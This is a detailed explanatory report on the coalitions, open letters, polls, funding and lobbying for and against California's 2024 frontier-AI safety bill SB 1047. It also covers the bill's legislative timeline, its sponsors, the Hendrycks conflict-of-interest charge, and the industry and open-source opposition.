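# Coalitions, open letters and public campaigns around California's SB 1047

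## What was SB 1047, and when could outsiders influence it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Other American states had already legislated on AI, but Kohler wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that none of those efforts had caused as much discussion and controversy.

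AI companies, investors, scientists, actors, labor unions and members of Congress took sides on SB 1047, many of them in public letters. To follow those letters, a reader needs to know roughly what the bill contained, a few terms, and the legislative calendar. The calendar matters because an argument that could sway a committee in June had to persuade the governor by September.

### What the bill required

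Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. From January 1, 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred retaliation against employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, although the final version allowed civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as after actual harm. The digest of the final text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* also lists smaller duties. Developers would have had to report safety incidents,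 and companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill also covered a new version of such a model if someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it (training it further for some purpose). These thresholds left out nearly every start-up's own models, but start-ups still had an indirect interest in the bill because many of them build on large models that other companies release.

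That interest was strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people in the 2024 debate called them open source. A developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer, so the shutdown requirement worried people who depended on such models, and Wiener accepted an amendment limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) reported that critics also worried that the mere threat of a lawsuit might discourage big companies from sharing their models with smaller ones.

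Journalists who summarized all this in a sentence described the bill in noticeably different ways. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, told Bloomberg's readers that companies would have to make sure their technology caused no major harm, which is a much stricter standard than reasonable care. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) described a duty to test systems for safety before release, which sounds milder. Pollsters had the same problem when they described the bill to voters in a few lines.

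The bill's text also kept changing. In April, when Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote their analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill still set up a state body to oversee the development of these models. The August amendments dropped that body, the Frontier Model Division, and left a nine-member board and some tasks for an existing agency. A letter complaining about a new bureaucracy was therefore accurate in spring but partly out of date by September.

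### Authors, sponsors and letters

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and carries it through, so Wiener was SB 1047's author. A sponsor is an outside organization that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it. In the US Congress, "sponsor" instead means the legislator who introduces the bill. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Economic Security California, the youth group Encode, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

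A sign-on letter is a public letter to officials that gets its influence from the number or standing of its signers. Officials read a letter from a single company, by contrast, to learn what the company knows and what it might do next, and the company's conditions often matter more than its arguments.

### Two kinds of worry about AI

SB 1047 was about catastrophic risk rather than present harms. In this debate, catastrophic risk meant the danger of mass casualties or very large damage, for example through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination by automated systems, deepfakes or lost work.

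Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks rather than the demonstrable ones of misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and displaced workers, Kohler recounts. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with many of those problems. The legislature was indeed considering such bills. Johnson (2024), reporting for CalMatters, listed several due for a vote in the same week, on automated discrimination, the use of dead people's voices and faces, and deepfakes that deceive voters. Wiener told KQED that California tends to pass separate bills on separate problems and then harmonize them, whereas the European Union and Colorado had each written one comprehensive law.

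His answer did not settle the matter, since legislators have limited attention and companies have limited tolerance for regulation. Someone worried mainly about deepfakes or jobs could reasonably see SB 1047 as a distraction, or as a first check on the companies causing those problems. Many alliances depended on which view a group took. Drafters who wanted a wide range of signers could also put both worries into one letter. Current and former employees of AI companies did this in a general letter on AI risk, which named entrenched inequality, misinformation and human extinction in a single sentence.

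A related disagreement was over what stage of AI the law should regulate. Most state AI laws deal with what a system produces or how people use it, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill's fundamental mistake was regulating the technology instead of its harmful applications. Someone could agree with Ng on this and still believe the catastrophic risks were real.

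### The Senate, February to May

In the first months, Wiener was the person most worth persuading, because a bill's author can abandon it or, early on, rewrite it with little political damage. Organizations could also register their support or opposition with committee staff, whose written analyses go to the members before a hearing. The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 2 and the Governmental Organization Committee heard it on April 23. On May 16, the bill cleared its last committee before the floor by 5–0, with two members not voting, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

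The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, ending opponents' chance to stop it there. The floor discussion lasted four minutes, according to CalMatters, which logs the length of each discussion.

### Assembly committees, June to mid-August

The Assembly gave the bill far more time, with 55 minutes in the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on June 18 and 42 minutes in the Judiciary Committee on July 2. These hearings were the best chance for experts and organizations to present detailed arguments to legislators. Staff could also relay outside letters to members. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its members, opens with a long quotation from the AI employees' letter on risk. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows that the Privacy Committee advanced the bill 8–0, with three members absent.

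Companies now wrote to legislators too. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, a major publisher of open-weight models, warned in a letter that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger the open-source models that start-ups rely on (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Wiener in an open letter that it could not support the bill without amendments, and specified what it wanted. KQED described Anthropic as the first major developer of generative AI to signal publicly that it was willing to work with Wiener. A bill's author has no reason to make concessions to a company that opposes the bill outright, but he can win conditional support by changing the text.

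Wiener kept changing the text. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions on June 5, June 20 and July 3, and two more in August.

On August 7 the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. The committee decides on all the listed bills in one sitting and takes no testimony, so outsiders have to make their case beforehand, in private talks with the chair, the Assembly's leaders and the bill's author. Many bills go no further, and no reason is recorded. The committee passed SB 1047 on August 15 by 11 votes to 3, with a promise of substantial amendments. These were added to the text on August 19 and 22, according to the bill history kept by FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service.

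### The floor votes, August 28 and 29

The text was almost settled, so members of the Assembly had only to decide whether to vote for it. Detailed suggestions were now of little use, and endorsements and warnings from well-known people mattered more because they helped members judge how a vote might hurt them politically. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, publicly criticized the bill, as did London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener. On Monday, August 26, Elon Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

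A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly however many members take part, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no, and attracts less notice. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records 48 ayes and 16 noes on SB 1047 on August 28. It also records that 77 members had answered the roll that morning, so 13 of them cast no vote on the bill. Missed votes are hard to interpret, because members also miss them for ordinary reasons.

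News outlets published other totals. LAist's story *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported 41–9, Campus Technology reported 45–15, and KQED printed both 41–9 and 41–16 on one page. The most likely explanation is that reporters filed as soon as the bill reached 41 votes and other members added their votes afterwards. The journal records a changed vote on another bill that same day, so the count was not final when the presiding officer announced it.

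Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote on it again. It agreed to the changes on August 29 by 30 votes to 9, after two minutes on the floor. This total also changed, and LegiScan's *Comments* page still shows an early count of 29–9. Reporters treated the vote as a formality, and it gave outsiders very little chance to influence the bill.

### The governor's month

After August 29, the decision rested with Governor Newsom. The legislature presented the bill to him on September 9, and he had until September 30 to sign or veto it, but he could not amend it. As of September 11, when Kohler published his commentary, Newsom had declined to take a position.

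Campaigners on both sides therefore appealed to the governor. A governor weighs things that a committee member can ignore, such as the state's economy, his standing outside California and the views of people in his party who have no vote in the legislature. This favored anyone who was famous or had access to him. It also gave both sides a reason to publish polls, which could suggest how voters would react if he signed or vetoed the bill.

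Newsom vetoed the bill a day before his deadline, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The legislature had until November 30 to override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not do so.

### Main letters, polls and endorsements of 2024

| Date | What happened | Position on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Current and former employees of AI companies publish a general letter on AI risk | None |
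| June | Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and a group of start-ups write to legislators | Against |
| By July | Meta writes to legislators | Against |
| July | Anthropic writes to Wiener | Support only if amended |
| July–September | AIPI, an advocacy group for regulation, and other supporters publish polls; CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, publicizes a rival one | AIPI finds majorities for; CalChamber's poll shows opposition |
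| August 6 | Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, publishes an essay in *Fortune* | Against |
| August 7 | AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig publish a joint letter | For |
| August 15 | Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress write to Newsom | Against |
| August 16 | Pelosi issues a statement | Against |
| August 21 | OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes to Wiener | Against |
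| August 21 | Anthropic writes to Newsom about the amended bill | Measured support |
| August 26 | Musk posts on X | For |
| By August 29 | Breed publishes an open letter | Against |
| September 9 | More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies write to Newsom | For |
| September | The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women write to Newsom | For |
| September 24 | More than 120 Hollywood figures publish an open letter to Newsom | For |

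## Who ran the campaign for the bill?

The three sponsors helped Wiener shape SB 1047 and ran much of the public campaign. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave technical advice, Encode Justice organized young people, and Economic Security California Action wanted the state to build a public computing cluster. Some opponents believed a single wealthy network was behind the bill, and in July 2024 critics alleged that its best-known figure, Dan Hendrycks, stood to make money from the bill.

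### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

Hendrycks, an AI researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The Action Fund is its lobbying arm. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that CAIS had set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking questions, and because ordinary charities face limits on lobbying. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication critical of the bill, later quoted the interview.

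Wiener was interested before the Action Fund existed, although people worried about AI risk had already spoken to him. Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled that a former girlfriend once went to Wiener's office to explain AI risk. Alexander also quoted a *New York Times* report that Wiener attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. That year Wiener published a statement of intent to legislate and asked the future sponsors to help him turn it into a full bill.

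Sources disagree about how much of the bill's text the Action Fund wrote. Pirate Wires claimed that it wrote the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because sponsors normally help with drafting and outside critics shaped the later amendments.

Hendrycks wanted the bill to make existing safety practices harder to undo. He told Bloomberg that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's October 2023 executive order, but that a later president could rescind it. Goldman (2024) repeated his remarks in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, and Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, reported the same motive in June. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, on his first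 day back in office.

CAIS had received most of its publicly recorded grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. CAIS received $5,160,000 in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*, 2022) and $4,025,729 in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety*, 2023). Open Philanthropy (2023) then recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations. The three grants, about $11 million in total, all went to CAIS rather than the Action Fund, and all came before Wiener introduced SB 1047. However, the exit grant would have helped keep CAIS running through most of the campaign.

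The Action Fund had its own large donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside recommenders to rate applicants. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,621,000 for the Action Fund and $1,146,000 for CAIS, the two largest amounts. The round was in the second half of 2024, so some of the money may have arrived too late to help the campaign for SB 1047. Alexander was one of six recommenders in the track that accounted for most of the Action Fund's total, which is relevant to his account of the campaign.

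### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). The group later shortened its name to Encode. It began much closer to the present-harms side of the AI debate than CAIS did. The Susan Crown Exchange, a foundation that supports youth groups, describes it as a coalition of young activists working for human rights, accountability and justice in AI, with a worldwide network of volunteers who lobby, organize and teach.

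Encode brought young people to a debate that otherwise consisted largely of engineers, investors and professors. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* shows that Revanur, of Encode, testified for the bill on April 2 and June 18, at the first committee hearing in each house. Her colleague Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, argued that without safeguards, young people would have to live with the damage AI had done. Astral Codex Ten quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, as saying that Encode also recruited more than 100 members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

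Encode's budget was probably far smaller than that of CAIS. Tallinn's 2024 round included $50,000 for Encode, about a thirtieth of the Action Fund's amount. Encode's *Donate* page names several other funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which pools money from several donors. That fund's awards usually range from $50,000 to $125,000, according to the Susan Crown Exchange. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from ordinary employees of frontier AI companies and says it has received some from staff at every one of them.

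### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action came to the bill from economic policy. Alexander called it a generic progressive nonprofit that wants many people to share the benefits of AI, and credited it with the idea of CalCompute, a state-owned computing cluster. Academics and others working in the public interest could have used the cluster to train their own models without asking venture capitalists for money. Alexander's sources did not tell him exactly how the idea ended up in a safety bill, but he wrote that someone apparently made a deal and the group's wish list and the safety advocates' became one bill.

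CalCompute gave the campaign an answer to people who feared that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies, because the bill would also have helped people outside those companies. The answer was modest, since the state would still have had to design the cluster and find money for it.

The group's director, Teri Olle, talked about corporate power more than the other sponsors did. After the veto, she blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to keep its profits and a hands-off government. Critics looking into the three sponsors' funding focused least on her group, which is not on the list of grants in Tallinn's 2024 round.

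### How the campaign worked

By September the campaign was aimed only at Governor Newsom, and the SB 1047 coalition built its website around reaching him. Supporters could open a ready-made post addressed to his account on X, sign a petition, or call his office with a script that began with the caller's name and town. The organizers also explained which keys to press in the office's phone menu and which options to choose on his online contact form.

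The scripts are mild. A caller would say that companies building the biggest models should have to test them for safety, and that "we can’t just trust the tech industry to regulate itself". The caller would then praise Newsom's leadership on climate change and marriage equality and ask him to lead on AI safety too. Neither the call script nor the sample message mentions extinction, biological weapons or any other catastrophe, so they could have suited both people worried about deepfakes and people worried about a rogue superintelligence.

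The organizers gave the opposite advice for letters. They suggested a few themes but provided no template, because they thought letters worked best if each was unique. Staff can recognize a form letter at once and count it without reading it. Organizations could sign a separate joint letter, but the person signing needed authority to do so for the group.

AI scientists, employees of AI companies and performers also wrote separate public letters supporting the bill. Each group could make the argument it was best placed to make, and each letter gave reporters a new story. Several appeared at useful moments: the scientists' letter on the day the bill went onto the suspense file, the employees' letter on the day Newsom received the bill, and the Hollywood letter six days before his deadline.

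The sponsors responded just as quickly to the veto, publishing a joint release the same day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), with statements from Wiener and all three organizations. It also listed a dozen people available for interviews, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, three former OpenAI employees and the actor Mark Ruffalo. Journalists had to request these interviews through an address at CAIS, so CAIS seems to have handled press requests for much of the coalition as well as the technical work.

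### What the sponsors' numbers can show

The sponsors reported in that release that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and that more than 7,000 people signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group. They also said more than 100 youth leaders backed the bill. These are the campaign's own figures, and the sponsors did not explain how they counted the calls.

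If the figure for calls is right, the governor's office received roughly 200 for each working day of the month. Staff would certainly have noticed that many, and the volume suggests that the coalition could get people to do something slightly inconvenient at short notice. It is very weak evidence of what Californians in general thought. The state has about 39 million residents, so even if every signer lived there, 7,000 signatures would represent fewer than one resident in 5,000. The website asked callers and writers to name their town, presumably because officials care more about their own constituents, but the sponsors did not report how many lived in California. "Youth leader" is an even looser category because it has no formal certification, and the number mainly reflects how many active young people Encode could reach.

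The sponsors also defined their coalition broadly. The release listed "77% of California voters" and "the California legislature" among those who "came together to support" the bill. The percentage came from a poll, and answering a poll does not make someone part of a campaign. Some legislators supported the bill with their votes, but others voted against it.

### The effective altruism charge

Goldman reported that Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" when someone posted a list of EA-affiliated groups that supported the bill, including some that Tallinn funded. Critics often made this complaint, suggesting that a small circle of donors with unusual beliefs had paid for the bill and for much of its apparent support.

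In the same article, Gandhi said the sponsors had tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues" and had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. Hendrycks had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. Neither comment was about the money, so the grant records are a better test of the charge.

The charge is largely accurate for CAIS and the Action Fund. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn gave or earmarked close to $14 million for the two organizations between 2022 and 2024. Tallinn's 2024 round also included $142,000 for AIPI, which ran most of the polls on the bill. Endorsements from several organizations that share a donor are weaker evidence of broad support than endorsements from the same number of unconnected organizations.

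The charge fits Encode less well. Tallinn's contribution was small, and several of Encode's other funders are general foundations. Encode received $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, but the institute's *Encode* (2025) gives a publication date of February 1, 2025, four months after the veto. Alexander joked that Economic Security California Action "isn’t part of our conspiracy", and nothing in the grant lists suggests otherwise. The labor unions that joined later had their own members and dues.

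People close to effective altruism probably supplied much of the campaign's expertise and early money, then found allies who had other reasons for supporting the bill. Opponents were right that this network mattered, but it could not have produced the whole coalition by itself.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The accusation against Hendrycks was more specific. On July 19, 2024, Pirate Wires argued that he was lobbying for a bill whose audit requirement would create a market he could profit from. Three days earlier, Gray Swan, whose website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", had announced its public launch with two AI safety products, Shade and Cygnet. Pirate Wires added that Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, which might give the company a head start if Britain passed a similar law.

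Hendrycks had already answered some of this on X. He compared the bill's auditors to an accounting firm such as PwC, saying they would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any effort to do so. Pirate Wires replied that an auditor would still need data, that a tool like Shade could collect it, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's products to meet the bill's other safety requirements.

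In a response published on July 25, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on SB 1047, would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Fortune (2024) later reported that Hendrycks had made the same promise on X. Private companies do not normally publish shareholder lists, so the public evidence that he followed through consists of these statements.

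Pirate Wires was right about the basic facts, and Gray Swan confirmed the most important one, that Hendrycks had a stake in the company, when it announced that he was giving it up. The article was weaker on how the bill would have made him money. The editors corrected an early version, which wrongly stated that the proposed Frontier Model Division would be able to designate the auditors, a power that would have made a friendly regulator very valuable to Gray Swan. Hendrycks's interest was still indirect, because a law that made developers take safety more seriously might well have increased Gray Swan's sales of safety tools, even if the company never performed an audit.

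The timing of Hendrycks's testimony is harder to defend. He testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch. The company was still operating in secret, so legislators who heard him could not have learned of his stake from any public announcement by the company. By the time the full Assembly voted in late August, he had publicly promised to give up the stake.

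Some of Hendrycks's defenders exaggerated how much he gave up. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, then corrected himself in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that Hendrycks says he turned down while serving as its safety adviser.

### The sponsors after the veto

Encode became the most prominent of the three. Calvin left the Action Fund to become Encode's general counsel, and the group co-sponsored SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 bill. This time Newsom signed the bill, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also revived CalCompute, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes as a plan for a state-owned cloud platform, with a report on its cost and governance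 due by January 1, 2027.

In early August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, OpenAI served two subpoenas for documents, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk over its plans to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Among other things, OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

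Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. Calvin said Musk does not fund Encode. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had not responded since.

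Both sides agree that OpenAI sent the subpoenas but disagree about why. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's donors, but it does not explain well why OpenAI demanded every message about a state bill. Some people at OpenAI were also uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn’t seem great", and added that he might be risking his career by saying so.

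The episode did not noticeably slow Encode down. It had three full-time employees in October 2025, and by the summer of 2026 its website listed a team of ten. Encode says it helped defeat a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws and helped pass New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier AI companies' safety practices, as SB 1047 would have done.

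## How did investors, start-ups and industry groups organize against it?

Trade associations for the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from the time Wiener introduced it in February. Start-up investors and engineers paid it less attention until about May, when some became increasingly vocal critics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Venture capital firms then ran a public campaign and hired lobbyists, while founders and open-source developers wrote objections to specific provisions. Trade associations and think tanks organized joint letters, and large companies sent their own.

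These opponents agreed that the bill would harm innovation, but at first they differed on what to do about it. Several asked for amendments in the spring and early summer, but by September most wanted a veto.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

The loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that managed about $42 billion. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. On the site, the firm claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

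Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, made its case at more length in a podcast interview, published in edited form on June 19 as *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that the law should punish people who misuse AI, not the developers of models. No amendment could have satisfied him, because the purpose of SB 1047 was to give developers duties. He asked listeners to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and post about it on Twitter.

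Midha also said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, and he later wrote that Y Combinator was among the first organizations he asked for comments that year. Most founders do not follow state legislation, so many were probably still surprised.

Y Combinator, an early investor in Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash, backs very young companies, and about half of those it was supporting in 2024 worked on AI. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, had already predicted on X that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect", according to Government Technology's *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*. In June the firm sent a letter signed by start-up founders to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, an issue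 of Politico's California newsletter, counted more than 140 founders. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* gave a similar number but described the signers as companies.

Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said it had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours. Y Combinator could evidently reach its founders quickly, and many were willing to sign, but few of them can have spent long reading the bill. The letter's most famous claim, that AI developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", was wrong.

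### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered both firms in a public letter on July 1. He called the jail claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic", as Transformer reported. The bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which means knowingly lying under oath. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a disaster would not have committed perjury.

He had three other main complaints about the firms' statements:

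- They had told start-ups that the bill created new liability for them, although it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. People harmed by any model, large or small, could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law.
- They had said companies could escape by leaving California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were.
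- They had said the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI. He answered that the requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear.

Wiener also asked both firms for detailed proposals, which he said he had not received. His tone was otherwise fairly friendly. In June he had told Gardiner and Korte that this was a dispute among friends, but a few days after his letter he told Fortune that he had not realized "how toxic the division is".

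Andreessen Horowitz responded a month later with a fourteen-page letter, a16z (2024), signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter is much more careful than the firm's podcast. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He still objected that executives would have to swear to statements about the likelihood and size of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure precisely. He argued that lawyers would therefore tell them to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates long and useless. This is a reasonable criticism of the provision, but it is a much milder claim than that founders would go to jail over someone else's misuse.

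Both men were partly right about civil liability. Ramaswamy argued that ordinary tort law has limited reach because software companies usually have contracts with their users, and courts tend not to let a customer sue for negligence over purely financial losses. That argument applies little to the disasters SB 1047 was about, since the people killed or injured would mostly have had no contract with the developer. But the bill did add penalties that tort law lacked. In the version Ramaswamy was discussing, the attorney general could seek 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, and could ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted. Only developers of covered models would have faced the fines, but a start-up using a model would also have lost it if it was deleted.

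They also disagreed about the bill's reach. Ramaswamy wrote that nothing in the text limited it to developers who did business in California, and that courts presume state laws stop at the state's borders, so a company could avoid the bill by moving. He also argued that the bill would burden interstate commerce so heavily that it violated the US Constitution. No court decided these questions. His evidence that companies would leave included Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union. That is a better comparison than an office move, although the companies withheld the products from customers and did not stop developing them. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that nobody would change their behavior to avoid the bill, and one called the idea "complete nonsense". They spoke anonymously and did not make those decisions, so their view is not conclusive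 either.

Ramaswamy's letter contained no replacement wording for the bill. He offered further talks but also argued that existing law already covered the harms Wiener feared.

### Would the bill have hurt small companies?

A typical Y Combinator company could not have trained a covered model. The American Prospect noted that $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model at the time. Wiener could therefore easily answer the "Little Tech" argument where it concerned the bill's direct requirements.

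Ramaswamy replied that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill's test applied to the cost of a single model, and a company can spread that much money over several models and several years. A start-up that can spend $100 million on one model is small only compared with Google or Microsoft.

Opponents also criticized how the threshold would work as technology improved, but they disagreed about whether it would catch more developers or fewer. Midha said that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon let developers match a 10^26-operation model with far fewer operations, so the bill would "quickly expand" to cover smaller developers. In an early letter, a coalition of think tanks used the same trend to argue the opposite, that a competitor could train an equally large model six months later for less than $100 million and escape regulation.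 The think tanks had the stronger argument, at least once the bill contained a dollar threshold. Midha's concern made more sense under an earlier version, which also covered models with performance similar to a 10^26-operation model's.

Ramaswamy used numbers to try to show how fast the bill's reach would grow. The bill then covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and he wrote that at least three existing models exceeded this figure, compared with none sixteen months earlier. His examples were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. But their developers had trained all three from scratch, so none was an example of what the provision described. His stronger point was that training runs were growing every year, by a factor of about four according to the research group Epoch AI. More companies would probably have crossed the threshold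 eventually, but only those with very large budgets.

The better argument for small firms concerned the open-weight models that they adapted but had not trained. Ramaswamy claimed that under the July text anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The final version addressed much of this concern by setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. But the companies that release large models might still stop releasing them if they feared being held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. Start-ups would then have to pay for access to a closed model or do without.

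The $100 million threshold does not resolve this objection, because a small company that is not regulated can still lose access to models it depends on. How serious that loss would have been depended on whether a few large developers kept releasing their models. The most important was Meta, whose Llama models had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta, which had good reason to know its own plans but also good reason to exaggerate, said the bill would discourage such releases.

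Opponents disagreed about which companies used derivative models. Chamber of Progress, a trade association, argued on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that start-ups and newcomers relied on frontier models, while large companies favored derivative models and would therefore be less affected. Ramaswamy thought start-ups made the derivatives. Both argued that the bill would hurt small companies, which suggests that some campaigners had reached that conclusion before working out how the harm would occur.

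### Founders and open-source developers

Open-source developers had been making the downstream argument before the venture firms took it up. Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the research lab Answer.AI and co-author of the fastai software library, sent the bill's drafters a personal submission on April 29 titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He and other open-source developers thought that letting many outsiders inspect a model made it safer, so a law that discouraged open release would undermine its own purpose.

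Howard mainly recommended regulating systems instead of models. A model is a set of trained parameters, and a system is the product that people use. In an update to a second article, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he reported learning from the Assembly's privacy committee that the definition in SB 1047 was supposed to describe systems. He now attributed the problems he had found to "a critical definition error". Wiener nevertheless defended the wording in his July letter, saying that both houses had agreed on it in consultation with European officials. Rewriting the bill to cover only systems would have been a much larger change than Howard's phrase suggests, because the bill's first duties applied before a developer had trained anything.

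The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, made the most specific requests. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it raised the problem of shutting down downloaded copies and examined the "limited duty exemption". This provision, found in early versions of the bill, would have excused sufficiently safe models from most of the requirements. Developers would have had to decide before training whether a model qualified. A model would not qualify if outside experts could later give it a dangerous ability through fine-tuning, and the Alliance argued that this ruled out nearly every model.

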